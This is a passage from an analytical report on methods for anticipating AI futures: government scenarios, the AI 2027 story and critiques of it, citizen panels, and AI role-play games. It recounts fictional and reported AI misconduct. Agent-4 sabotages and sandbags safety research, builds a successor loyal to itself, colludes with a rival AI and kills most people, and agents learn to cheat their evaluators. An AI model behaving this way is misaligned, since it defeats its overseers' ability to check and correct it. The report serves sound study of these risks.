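GO-Science, by contrast, kept its scenarios broad and invited each department to work out the details for its own field. The Department of Health and Social Care did so and tested its versions in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. But the department assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the three scenarios with the most advanced systems. Its plans may therefore be less well tested against AI that disappoints than against AI that works. Disappointing AI is probably the bigger concern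 for a hospital buying software in 2026.

### Scenarios that date quickly

GO-Science outlined its first scenarios in a 2023 paper on frontier AI. It published the full versions in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* in April 2025, when the work behind them was already well over a year old. It replaced them 14 months later, in June 2026.

Other scenarios have dated too. In the "Plateau" scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a shortage of data limits progress by 2026, and AI agents learn to cheat the software that checks their work. METR's tests in 2026 showed continued rapid progress, so the main premise looks wrong so far, but METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that agents did learn to cheat. A reader who dismissed the scenario because of its premise would have missed a useful warning.

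Even the 2026 GO-Science set may be cautious. In its middle trajectory, where progress simply continues, AI completes tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer by 2030. METR's trend lines reach tasks of that length by February 2028 at the latest, though only at a 50% success rate. GO-Science assumes much greater reliability, which would explain some of the delay. It also says it did not simply extend METR's data, so officials shouldn't take "continued" to mean that those trend lines continue unchanged.

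Practitioners reply that scenarios are not predictions. GO-Science gives no likelihoods and expects the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios. It also left out any British policy response, so that departments could test their own. When GO-Science reviewed its five original uncertainties in 2026, it kept them with small changes but rewrote every scenario. This suggests that a department should learn the uncertainties and expect the scenarios to be replaced.

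I find the reply about prediction only partly convincing. A scenario need not come true to be useful, but a planner who has no idea how likely it is can't decide how much to spend on precautions. Pavel and colleagues defend their extreme scenarios by arguing that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify a response. That is true, but whether a particular response is justified depends on how small the chance is and how much the response costs.

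A break-even calculation can help when people disagree about how likely a scenario is. Suppose the clause that lets the health service change suppliers costs £10 million, and would save £100 million if progress is fast and two companies control it, but nothing otherwise. The clause is worth buying if that scenario has more than a 10% chance. The engineer might put the chance at 60% and the economist at 20%, but they would still agree to buy the clause.

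## What does one detailed story add to a set of short scenarios?

Short scenarios describe what the world might look like in 2030 and skip most of the events that lead there. In GO-Science's Take-Off, automated research sets off rapid self-improvement, but readers don't learn who could have stopped it or why they didn't. Anyone writing a long scenario has to decide these things, because somebody has to act in every chapter.

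The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. The authors call it their best guess and say they aimed for predictive accuracy, so they can't fully answer criticism of its predictions by saying that a scenario isn't a forecast.

### Where the numbers came from

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, wrote most of the first draft in early 2024 with help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Thomas Larsen joined them later that year, and Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security. The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with events up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from over 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make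 it more engaging.

The website also carries numerical forecasts, but the team chose the story's most important date before it finished the timing forecasts. Lifland explained to Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that by the time those forecasts were finished, moving the story by a year would have taken a great deal of work.

| Element of the story | Where it came from |
|---|---|
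| Growth in computing power | Dean's forecast, which the team made early and carried into the story |
| AI that outperforms the best human coders by March 2027 | Kokotajlo's judgement in 2024; a later model made 2027 one of the likeliest years |
| Gaps between later milestones | Partly a model of how much AI speeds up research |
| Shape of the time-horizon curve in that model | Lifland's judgement |
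| The AI's goals | One hypothesis from a list, which Lifland remembers rating at perhaps 10% or 20% |

### From faster coding to automated research

Kokotajlo and colleagues measure automation by how much it speeds up algorithmic progress. A speed-up of 3 means that OpenBrain does in one week what would take three weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
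| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 runs experiments almost as well as top experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 does all the coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 does most of the research, under human direction | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 does AI research better than any human | 50 |

In March, progress only quadruples, which is surprisingly low given that OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed. This is because experiments still need computing power, and the AI lacks "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. OpenBrain then trains Agent-3 on research problems to improve its taste. By June, most of the human researchers can no longer contribute usefully, but losing the best of them would still halve the speed of research.

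A growth model can represent this bottleneck with one parameter. The story describes which people remain useful and why they later stop being useful, and a machine-learning researcher can dispute that explanation. Someone who thinks taste takes years to train should reject the jump from 4 to 10 in three months, and therefore most of the story after it.

The story also connects research to security. Because Agent-2 speeds up AI research, China has a strong motive to steal the model, and does so in February 2027. The theft narrows OpenBrain's lead, which makes its managers less willing to stop when they find problems.

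### One vote and two endings

In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research that might reveal its real goals. When the researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it does better on some safety tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. The evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, and the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the concerns, and a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

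In Kokotajlo and colleagues' race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which gains the trust of the government and the army. It later makes a secret bargain with China's AI, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the company pauses for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

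The two endings start from the same meeting but differ in more than the decision made there, because the slowdown ending also requires the safety work to succeed quickly. Lifland told Filan that the team tried to write a version in which the work took longer, but could not find believable politics to go with it. The failed attempt is useful because it shows how much their hopeful ending depends on luck, though other writers might have made the slower version believable. In July 2026, several team members published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario built around the policies they would like governments to adopt.

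### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% per step, it is about 35%.

Readers tend to feel that a detailed story is more probable than a vague one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in 1983. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, and 85% of respondents thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The first cannot be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

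Professional forecasters did no better. Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break were, and this group gave a higher probability. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine. Similarly, the theft of Agent-2 may make an arms race seem more likely to readers who had doubted it.

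Lifland accepts that the details are individually unlikely. He told Filan that the team aimed for the most likely outcome on the main points, such as timing and the government's involvement, and then had to fill in the rest. He also thinks that once everyone defers to AI systems with the wrong goals, humans lose control one way or another, so the particular weapon hardly matters. If he is right, 11% is the wrong number to use for the chance that humans lose control at all. But that depends on the main points being likely, and the story's vividness isn't evidence that they are.

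He also points out that a writer who always picks the most likely event will write a story that is too calm. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't happen, but the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. A realistic story should therefore include a few improbable events, even though critics can easily single out each one as unlikely.

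### The authors grade themselves

A detailed story is easier to check than a vague one. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the AI 2027 story. On their scale, if a measure makes eight months of predicted progress in twelve months, its pace is about 67%.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
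| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Their headline figure was 65%, which they got by averaging the predictions within each category, such as computing power, and then combining the categories. Counting each of the 15 predictions separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider a weaker sign of progress than what AI can do.

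Results depend heavily on which prediction they are compared with. For example, the time horizon grew at 104% of the pace predicted by a typical run of the team's 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace predicted by the curve on the website, which contained an error.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the overall estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. Part of that rise may not reflect faster progress, because they had also dropped the old test-score predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which was far off. They conceded that China had apparently not merged its AI projects, which it does by mid-2026 in the story, and that a survey showed no growth in public concern with AI. Their estimate that Chinese systems were six months behind was nearly right.

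They deserve credit for publishing these mistakes. But they chose the measures and the weights, and they had to estimate some of the outcomes themselves, including how much AI speeds up research. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions stress-test influential AI forecasts and compare them with outcomes, as other fields do with climate and economic models.

Even an independent grader could so far assess only the easier half of the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they based the events of 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends, and that their uncertainty grows substantially after that. The story's two endings depend on the AI's alignment, meaning whether it has the goals its developers intended. One reader of the grading by Lifland and Kokotajlo objected that nobody can check claims about alignment until something goes wrong.

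### The 2021 story

Kokotajlo is known partly for an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In it he anticipated models that reason step by step, $100 million training runs, and sweeping US controls on chip exports.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander lists Kokotajlo's wrong predictions, including a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Kokotajlo also expected the chip controls in 2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both arrived in late 2022. So in 2021 he sometimes expected progress to be slower than it was, and in 2025 he expected it to be faster than it was.

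This is an impressive record for a single author, but Alexander was grading a colleague. Selection is also a problem, because people whose 2021 stories turned out wrong are unlikely to attract much attention with a sequel.

### The curve that reaches infinity

The most technical criticism concerns the model behind the 2027 date. In 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal objected that the model's results depended heavily on the assumption that time horizons might grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last, and that there was little evidence for this. Lifland had given superexponential growth a 45% chance, steady doubling 45% and slower growth 10%.

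A simplified calculation shows why the assumption matters so much. Suppose an AI's time horizon is 15 minutes and the first doubling takes four months. Reaching a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 13 doublings. The last column starts from a horizon about a thousand times shorter, which adds ten doublings.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a working year | Time from a horizon 1,000 times shorter |
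|---|---|---|
| Same length | 52 months | 92 months |
| 10% shorter | 30 months | 36 months |
| 15% shorter | 23 months | 26 months |

If every doubling takes the same amount of time, starting with a much weaker AI adds more than three years. If each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, it adds less than three months, so today's measurements barely affect the answer.

The team corrected several errors and in July 2025 moved the model's median date back by 1.5 years. But Lifland kept the assumption of superexponential growth, and by the time he spoke to Filan he gave it a 90% probability. He argues that an AI better than the best humans at every task would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve must eventually bend upwards. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the curve will bend, and he admits that setting the curve's shape is one of the method's biggest weaknesses.

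The team has since added two methods, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding. For the second, Lifland and colleagues assume that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that the speed-up is 2 today, that the doubling time is five months, and that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI once the speed-up reaches 20. That difference must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the speed-up today is only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, the date is a year later. If it is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, the date is September 2027.

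Kokotajlo finds it encouraging that all three methods give similar dates. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the story's whole account of how AI changes the world. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but took decades to have their full effect. A new method has to become a useful product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work. Each stage has its own delays, especially where mistakes can kill people; a hospital, for example, can't safely learn how an AI behaves on its wards faster than patients arrive.

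Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's abilities from its power. A very capable system controls a bank or an army only if people give it that control, and companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep supervising it. They expect many people's jobs to shift to directing and checking AI. They would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents than organise policy around a possible superintelligence.

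Narayanan and Kapoor's account does not require AI to stop improving. If automated research produced better methods every week, more methods would be waiting for products, approval and trained staff. The account is weaker against *AI 2027*, where the first organisation to hand over control is an AI company, which can let AI run its research without permission from an outside institution such as a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the company would still need the outside world's cooperation to turn better software into power.

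### What would tell the accounts apart?

Higher test scores won't settle disagreements about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can expect the same scores as others but a later arrival date, because they think the tests measure human-level AI badly.

The speed-up in AI research is a better measure. In the story it is 1.9 by the end of 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, on a somewhat different measure. Sceptics and believers can both accept a figure near 2, but they should disagree about how fast it will rise. The story depends on a speed-up of 10 by June 2027, or by about March 2028 if events move at 75% of the predicted pace. If the speed-up were still close to 2 in spring 2028, that would mean the story's central mechanism had failed rather than been delayed.

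The forum post *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecasts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of that year. Christmas 2027 is probably too early to judge, because at 75% of the pace predicted in the OpenBrain story, the company's superhuman coder would arrive only around November, and people could argue for months over what counts as meaningful.

If the speed-up does reach 10, the next thing to watch is who makes the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor would still be right about most of the economy if hospitals and banks took years to change and people kept the authority to overrule their AI systems, but they would be wrong about the AI companies if managers there approved research they could no longer follow. Outsiders would need access to company records to find out, and METR had only partial access at Anthropic. In the story, the public first hears of Agent-4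 through a leak.

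## What do workshops and panels with the public add?

AI researchers, forecasters and officials produced most of the scenarios described so far. The two main arguments for also involving the public are that people who will live with a technology may foresee effects that specialists miss, and that decisions that affect everyone may not be legitimate if only specialists make them.

These are arguments for inviting different people. Receptionists and patients are the people to ask about how an AI receptionist could fail, even though they aren't typical of the whole country. A panel meant to provide legitimacy needs a cross-section of the population, most of whom have never worked on a reception desk.

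AI governance already has a legitimacy problem in the United States. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to regulate AI, but that confidence in both the government and technology executives has collapsed. It argues that involving the public could help rebuild that confidence. This may be true, but people could also become more cynical if they spend several days advising a government that then ignores them.

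### Jungk and Müllert's future workshop

Robert Jungk and Norbert Müllert developed the future workshop so that ordinary citizens could plan their own future instead of leaving it to experts. For example, a doctor's surgery considering an AI system to answer its phones could invite 20 patients and staff to a workshop.

1. In the criticism phase, participants list whatever worries them, and the facilitator groups the complaints into themes. One patient says that when her father rang about a prescription, the receptionist noticed he was short of breath. She fears that an AI would only process the prescription.
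2. In the imagination phase, they turn the complaints into wishes and describe the best surgery they can think of. Nobody may object that an idea is unrealistic. One group imagines a surgery where any caller can reach a person within a minute.
3. In the implementation phase, they ask what prevents each wish from coming true, and agree on what to do next. The surgery might let the AI book routine appointments, keep one line for human receptionists, and count the callers who hang up.

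The order matters because people would drop most of the ideas if they could raise practical objections earlier. A facilitator could also adapt the exercise to automated AI research by adding that the supplier's AI now designs its own replacement every month. The patients couldn't judge how likely this was, but a receptionist might well ask who would notice a fault that the previous version didn't have.

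Barnett and colleagues note that workshop participants don't all engage equally, and with only 20 people in the room, one confident speaker can change the result.

### 119 stories about the news

A survey can collect stories from more people than a workshop can, and participants can't interrupt one another. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) recruited EU residents through an online survey panel. To cover three kinds of expertise, they chose 52 news consumers, 52 content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and 52 technology developers.

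Each person wrote a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news environment in five years' time. The story needed a setting, a plot, and a main character from the writer's own group. The researchers blocked pasting to discourage people from using a chatbot. They kept 119 stories after removing 20 that were off topic and 17 that showed at least two of four warning signs of AI use, such as a writing time under 20 minutes.

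Two of the three researchers independently read the same 30 stories, listed the impacts they found, and compared their lists. One of them then coded the remaining stories, adding new impacts as they appeared. All three agreed on the final scheme, which contained fifty impacts under ten themes: well-being, labour, autonomy, legal rights, media quality, security, trustworthiness, politics, social cohesion and education.

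The researchers also asked whether a legal duty to label AI-generated content would have changed the story.

| Group | Stories | Concerns it stressed more than the others | Labels highly effective | Labels not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 35 | Well-being, trust in the news | 39% | 15% |
| Content creators | 41 | Media quality | 34% | 29% |
| Technology developers | 43 | Security | 44% | 18% |

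Nearly every story described a decline in the quality of the media, and job losses were common in all three groups. Kieslich and colleagues compared the stories with experts' lists of risks from language models and image generators, which concentrate on harm to society and consumers. The stories added the economic pressure on news workers and the moral compromises that result. In one, a journalist has to choose between an unreliable AI system and slower research of his own. The story shows why a conscientious person might publish misinformation, a risk that may already be on an expert list.

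The experts did better on environmental harm, which several of their lists include and none of the 119 stories mentions. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that the stories omitted it partly because the study's instructions directed attention to the media. They recommend using public stories alongside expert lists.

The instructions may also have affected which impacts participants named. Before writing, participants could read notes on generative AI that described its limitations as accuracy, attribution and bias. All three appeared among the fifty impacts, and inaccuracy was especially common. Many participants would surely have thought of inaccuracy anyway, but the study can't show how many. It also can't show whether people expect AI to do more harm than good, because participants were asked only about harm.

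The differences between groups are suggestive at best. The gap in scepticism about labels is based on eleven content creators and five news consumers. About 89% of the writers were white and 71% had a degree, so they varied more in occupation than in background.

### How much control do participants get?

Barnett and colleagues searched the main digital library of computing research for papers published between 2015 and January 2025 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. They found 59, of which 21 were mainly about AI, and sorted them by how much power the participants had.

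| Level | What participants could do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank, choose between or comment on the options | 21 |
| Include | Change options that the researchers had created | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help to create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Shape the whole process and decide the outcome, as equal partners or more | 5 |
| No participation | Nothing; the researchers wrote and judged the scenarios themselves | 3 |

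Non-experts played an important part in writing or evaluating the scenarios in 64% of the papers. The most common level of participation was consultation, and experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers at that level. This limited non-experts' influence, because people who can only react to a scenario can reject it but have little chance to bring up a future that the experts missed.

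At the other extreme, researchers worked with ovaHimba communities in Namibia and Angola, whose members walked through their surroundings together and discussed what technology they would like there. Such work depends on years of contact between researchers and a community, which helps explain why only five papers reached the highest level.

The review measures participation but doesn't test whether more of it produced better scenarios. It also covers only one library and includes many design projects, where consulting users is normal, so the 64% probably overstates how often non-experts help write scenarios about AI.

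### Measuring opinion before and after

A deliberative poll is meant to show what a whole country would want, which none of these other exercises can do. It gives a representative sample of the public the time and information to form a considered opinion. The organisers survey the participants, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey.

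A deliberative poll estimates what people would think about a subject if they had considered it, while an ordinary poll records what they think now, even if they have never considered it before. The results of a deliberative poll may therefore differ from current public opinion, and a politician who acts on them may still anger voters who never saw the briefing given to participants.

Opinions can also change for other reasons, such as an AI scandal in the same week. Organisers therefore often survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. If support for a rule rose from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 55% in the control group, deliberation would account for about seven of the twelve percentage points. A Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) poll on chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States had 1,545 participants and a control group of 1,108.

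Other samples are much smaller. In October 2025 the lab held *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which covered a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. It had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points for the national sample and nearly 14 for Colorado. The Colorado sample is big enough to reveal a large difference from the rest of the country, but a modest one could easily go undetected.

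A month later, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated online about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the samples were nationally representative, and academics and civil society groups checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing them from a user's location or language.

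The condition about approval is more useful to a designer than a plain yes or no. But neither the lab's summary nor the one by Meta, a sponsor, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, gives figures for opinion before and after deliberation, so readers of the summaries can't tell whether it changed anyone's mind.

Such figures are available for a workshop on AI regulation that vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, held in December 2024. The organisers used an earlier online survey to find statements that divided people. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) compares participants' opinions on five of these statements before and after they talked. Only 30% changed their opinion on the claim that the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, which suggests that views on it were fairly fixed.

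To measure whether opinions converged, the study divides their standard deviation after the discussion by their standard deviation before it, since the share of people who changed their opinions doesn't show whether they moved closer together. An index below 1 means that opinions converged. For example, if the standard deviation fell from 1.5 points to 1.2, the index would be 0.8. As in Delphi rounds, some of the convergence may come from people giving in to the majority.

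A citizens' assembly also writes recommendations. For the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. The assembly's 40 members made 20 proposals, which centred on privacy, transparency and human control. The centre surveyed 734 residents beforehand, but survey answers can't be compared directly with a list of proposals, so the results don't show how much the 40 members changed their minds.

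### Who sets the agenda, and who listens?

Critics worry that whoever writes the briefing can steer the result. Outside reviewers can correct a biased briefing, but they usually have less influence over what the panel discusses. Companies that build agents sponsored the forum on agents, which asked how people should use them. A panel with a different sponsor might have asked whether companies should sell agents at all.

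An additional survey between the briefing and the discussion can separate their effects, which a control group can't do. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The organisers surveyed its members before they received any information, after the presentations and study materials, and again after three days of deliberation, as *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes. If opinions change mostly between the first and second surveys, critics should look closely at the materials. Organisers could go further and give randomly chosen groups different briefings.

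Participants also tend to stay close to the technology they know. Kieslich and colleagues asked for stories set about five years ahead, and many writers described fake videos, clickbait and lost jobs, which were already in the news in 2023. Specialists do this too. The military experts who advised on the Australian stories about AI ruled out a system that talked like a person. But unless the organisers invite specialists, a public panel rarely has anyone who can explain what the next generation of systems might do. A detailed scenario could help, although it would give the organisers another way to steer the discussion.

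Cost depends on the method. Kieslich and colleagues' 156 writers received about £1,750 in total, excluding any fees to the survey company. Citizens' assemblies are much more demanding. DemocracyNext, which promotes them, counts over 1,000 such processes worldwide but concedes that they are slow, resource-intensive and hard to scale up. Simulated citizens would be cheaper, but those that researchers built from the South Korean panel's survey records reproduced neither the panel's original opinions nor how those opinions changed.

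The most serious objection is that sponsors can ignore the outcome. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, including AI's effects on it. The Commission said the proposals would "inform its work", which commits it to almost nothing.

The proposals a panel discusses can also change soon afterward. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes how Colorado reworked its law within a year of the deliberative poll, after a federal lawsuit and an executive order critical of such laws. This doesn't prove that legislators ignored the panel.

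A permanent assembly could revisit a subject when the law or the technology changed, and a University of Edinburgh report recommends one for Britain. Sponsors could also promise in advance to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date and to explain why they reject any.

### Could a panel consider automated AI research?

None of these panels considered what would follow if AI systems took over most AI research. In the closest proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would be independent of AI companies and national governments, which would protect it from sponsors' influence but leave it without an obvious way to make a company slow down.

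A panel could decide how much risk people would accept for faster medical progress, who should have the power to stop automated research, and how strong the evidence of danger must be before they stop it. It couldn't settle how quickly the research would accelerate, because that is a technical question.

A citizens' assembly would have to do its work before an emergency begins. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's lead is only two months when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and nobody could organise an assembly in that time. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* suggests that assemblies set the limits of emergency action in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them. For example, an assembly could decide years beforehand that a company must suspend any system that its own safety team suspects of sabotaging research. The committee would then have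 to debate whether the evidence met that standard, and could not keep using Agent-4 merely because a rival was close behind.

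## How do role-play games about AI work, and what have they found?

In a role-play game about AI, people play committees, companies and governments for a few hours, make decisions and see the consequences. The designers hope to learn what people do under pressure and to give the players some practice. Nobody knows, for example, whether a frightened committee would respect the limits a citizens' assembly had set for an emergency.

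Armies have taught strategy with wargames since the Prussians developed them in the late 18th century. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) draws on earlier writing about games and forecasting to list five conditions that favour role-play: several decision-makers affect the outcome, nobody knows their full range of options, large organisations may have to work together, big changes are likely, and the decision-makers are in conflict. A race to automate AI research meets all five. Someone writing a scenario about that race has to invent both sides' moves, which makes it hard for either side to surprise the other.

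### Who decides what happens?

Games differ in length and in adjudication, or how the results of players' moves are decided. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three main types.

| Type | Length | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Decision game | One to two hours | Usually none; players say what they would do and explain why |
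| Tabletop exercise | Longer, often half a day | One facilitator, sometimes with a matrix that scores actions by the resources behind them |
| Full-scale wargame | Several days, sometimes over a week | A team of neutral adjudicators, called a white cell |

Full-scale wargames represent complicated events in the most detail, but they take months or even more than a year to prepare. In that time, the AI technology described in the briefing can become obsolete.

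If a facilitator decides the outcomes, players can attempt anything they can describe, but her opinions determine what happens in the game. Fixed rules make games easier to compare and harder for one person to steer, but they allow only the futures that the designer thought of. Most games about AI combine fixed rules with a facilitator's judgement.

### Inside Intelligence Rising

The best-documented of these games, Intelligence Rising, began as free-form role-play. Players chose their own parts, from presidents to campaigners, and a facilitator decided what their actions achieved. Avin and colleagues describe one game that ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, most people content because they received a universal basic income, and newspapers reporting that AGI existed. The researchers ran over 30 events in the first two years, but the sessions varied so much that they had difficulty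 identifying patterns.

From 2019 the designers added fixed teams and rules. Two teams play the US and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. A turn covers about two years and goes as follows.

1. The teams negotiate, in public or in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything from a tariff to an invasion.
3. Each team divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries must come before others.
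4. The teams commit themselves before they see one another's choices, and may keep any of them secret.
5. The facilitator resolves all the actions together. She considers each team's budget and its soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power, and often rolls dice.
6. She describes the new state of the world, and the next turn begins.

The tree has four levels, and the highest is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New technologies also bring "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but in some outcomes everyone loses.

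When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll partly determines whether it is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. For example, if each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 49% with two systems and 34% with three. A race is therefore dangerous in the game even if no team is especially careless.

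### An invented turn

This invented turn, including its numbers, shows how such a game could explore what happens if AI systems take over most AI research. It is 2028, and Alphabet has just automated most of its research. The facilitator rules that this doubles the company's research capacity, from four dice to eight.

| Team | Policy actions | Research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Offers Alphabet cheap electricity in return for safety reports; secretly helps to guard its servers | One die on safety |
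| China | Proposes a treaty to limit automated research; secretly tries to steal Alphabet's systems | One die on safety |
| Alphabet | Promises to publish its safety research; recruits Tencent's best scientists | Seven dice on capability, one on safety |
| Tencent | Secretly lends China its cyber power; buys more chips | Three dice on capability |

A capability project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. Alphabet rolls seven dice, so its chance is 1 − (5/6)⁷, or 72%. Tencent rolls three, so its chance is 42%. Alphabet rolls a six and Tencent doesn't, so only Alphabet's project succeeds.

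The facilitator then decides that the theft will succeed on a roll of three or higher, because China and Tencent have more cyber power than the defenders. She rolls a four. Tencent now has a copy of Alphabet's automated researchers, but the rules don't cover how long Tencent needs to get them working, so she settles on one turn.

Meanwhile, software companies have laid off thousands of programmers. Both governments have used up their policy actions, so nobody responds, and the facilitator lowers global stability from five to four. When Tencent's research capacity doubles in the next turn, the American players will guess why and will probably conclude that China proposed the treaty to distract them.

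The turn provides no evidence about how much automation would speed up research, because the facilitator assumed a doubling. A growth model is better for estimating that. The game instead shows how the theft and the treaty were connected. China's players wanted both, but the theft ruined their chances of getting the treaty. The game also shows how much depends on the facilitator's rulings. If the facilitator had ruled that Tencent needed three turns to use what it had stolen, the theft would hardly have mattered.

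### Forty-three games, mostly from memory

Three facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues identified recurring patterns in these games.

The facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes by how present they had been. They did so for 17 of the 43 games. They had also written client reports on about a quarter of the games. Alexander Saeri, the only author who hadn't run any games, gave each facilitator a document compiling the forms he had filled in. Each facilitator then separately listed what policymakers ought to know, which storylines recurred, and how his own views had changed. Finally, the three facilitators grouped their answers in a session that Saeri led.

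The results are therefore mostly recollections, which is why the frequencies are so vague. The study links most of the patterns to particular rules.

| Recurring pattern | How common | Relevant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race to build more advanced AI | Almost always, if research is public | Teams have separate conditions for winning |
| Teams spy on rivals and steal research | Among the commonest events | Teams have cyber power and secret actions |
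| Governments form blocs with companies from their own country | Usual | Each government has a company from its own country |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Quite a few games | Military and cyber power can stop a rival's project |
| Signatories break agreements to slow down | Common in the few games with such agreements | The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply |
| Governments react too late | Usual | Each new technology brings new problems |

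Players representing China and a Chinese company often sit together and plan as a single team, even though the facilitator introduces them as separate. Those representing American companies usually side with the US government too, but they deceive it much more often.

Companies in these games also tend to postpone safety work. They spend a lot of time persuading governments that safety matters, put most of their own research into capability, and then hurry to fill the safety gaps just before deployment. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offers the deploying team the option to wait. No team has delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players came from a community that worries about AI safety.

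That result is unlikely to be luck. If teams chose to wait in one game out of ten, the chance of seeing no delays in 40 games would be only 1.5%. But the rules of the game may explain it. Teams often reach the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a player who waits gives up her chance of winning and has no later turn in which to benefit. A real company would continue to exist, so it could benefit later from having waited. The designers could test this explanation by hiding which turn is the last.

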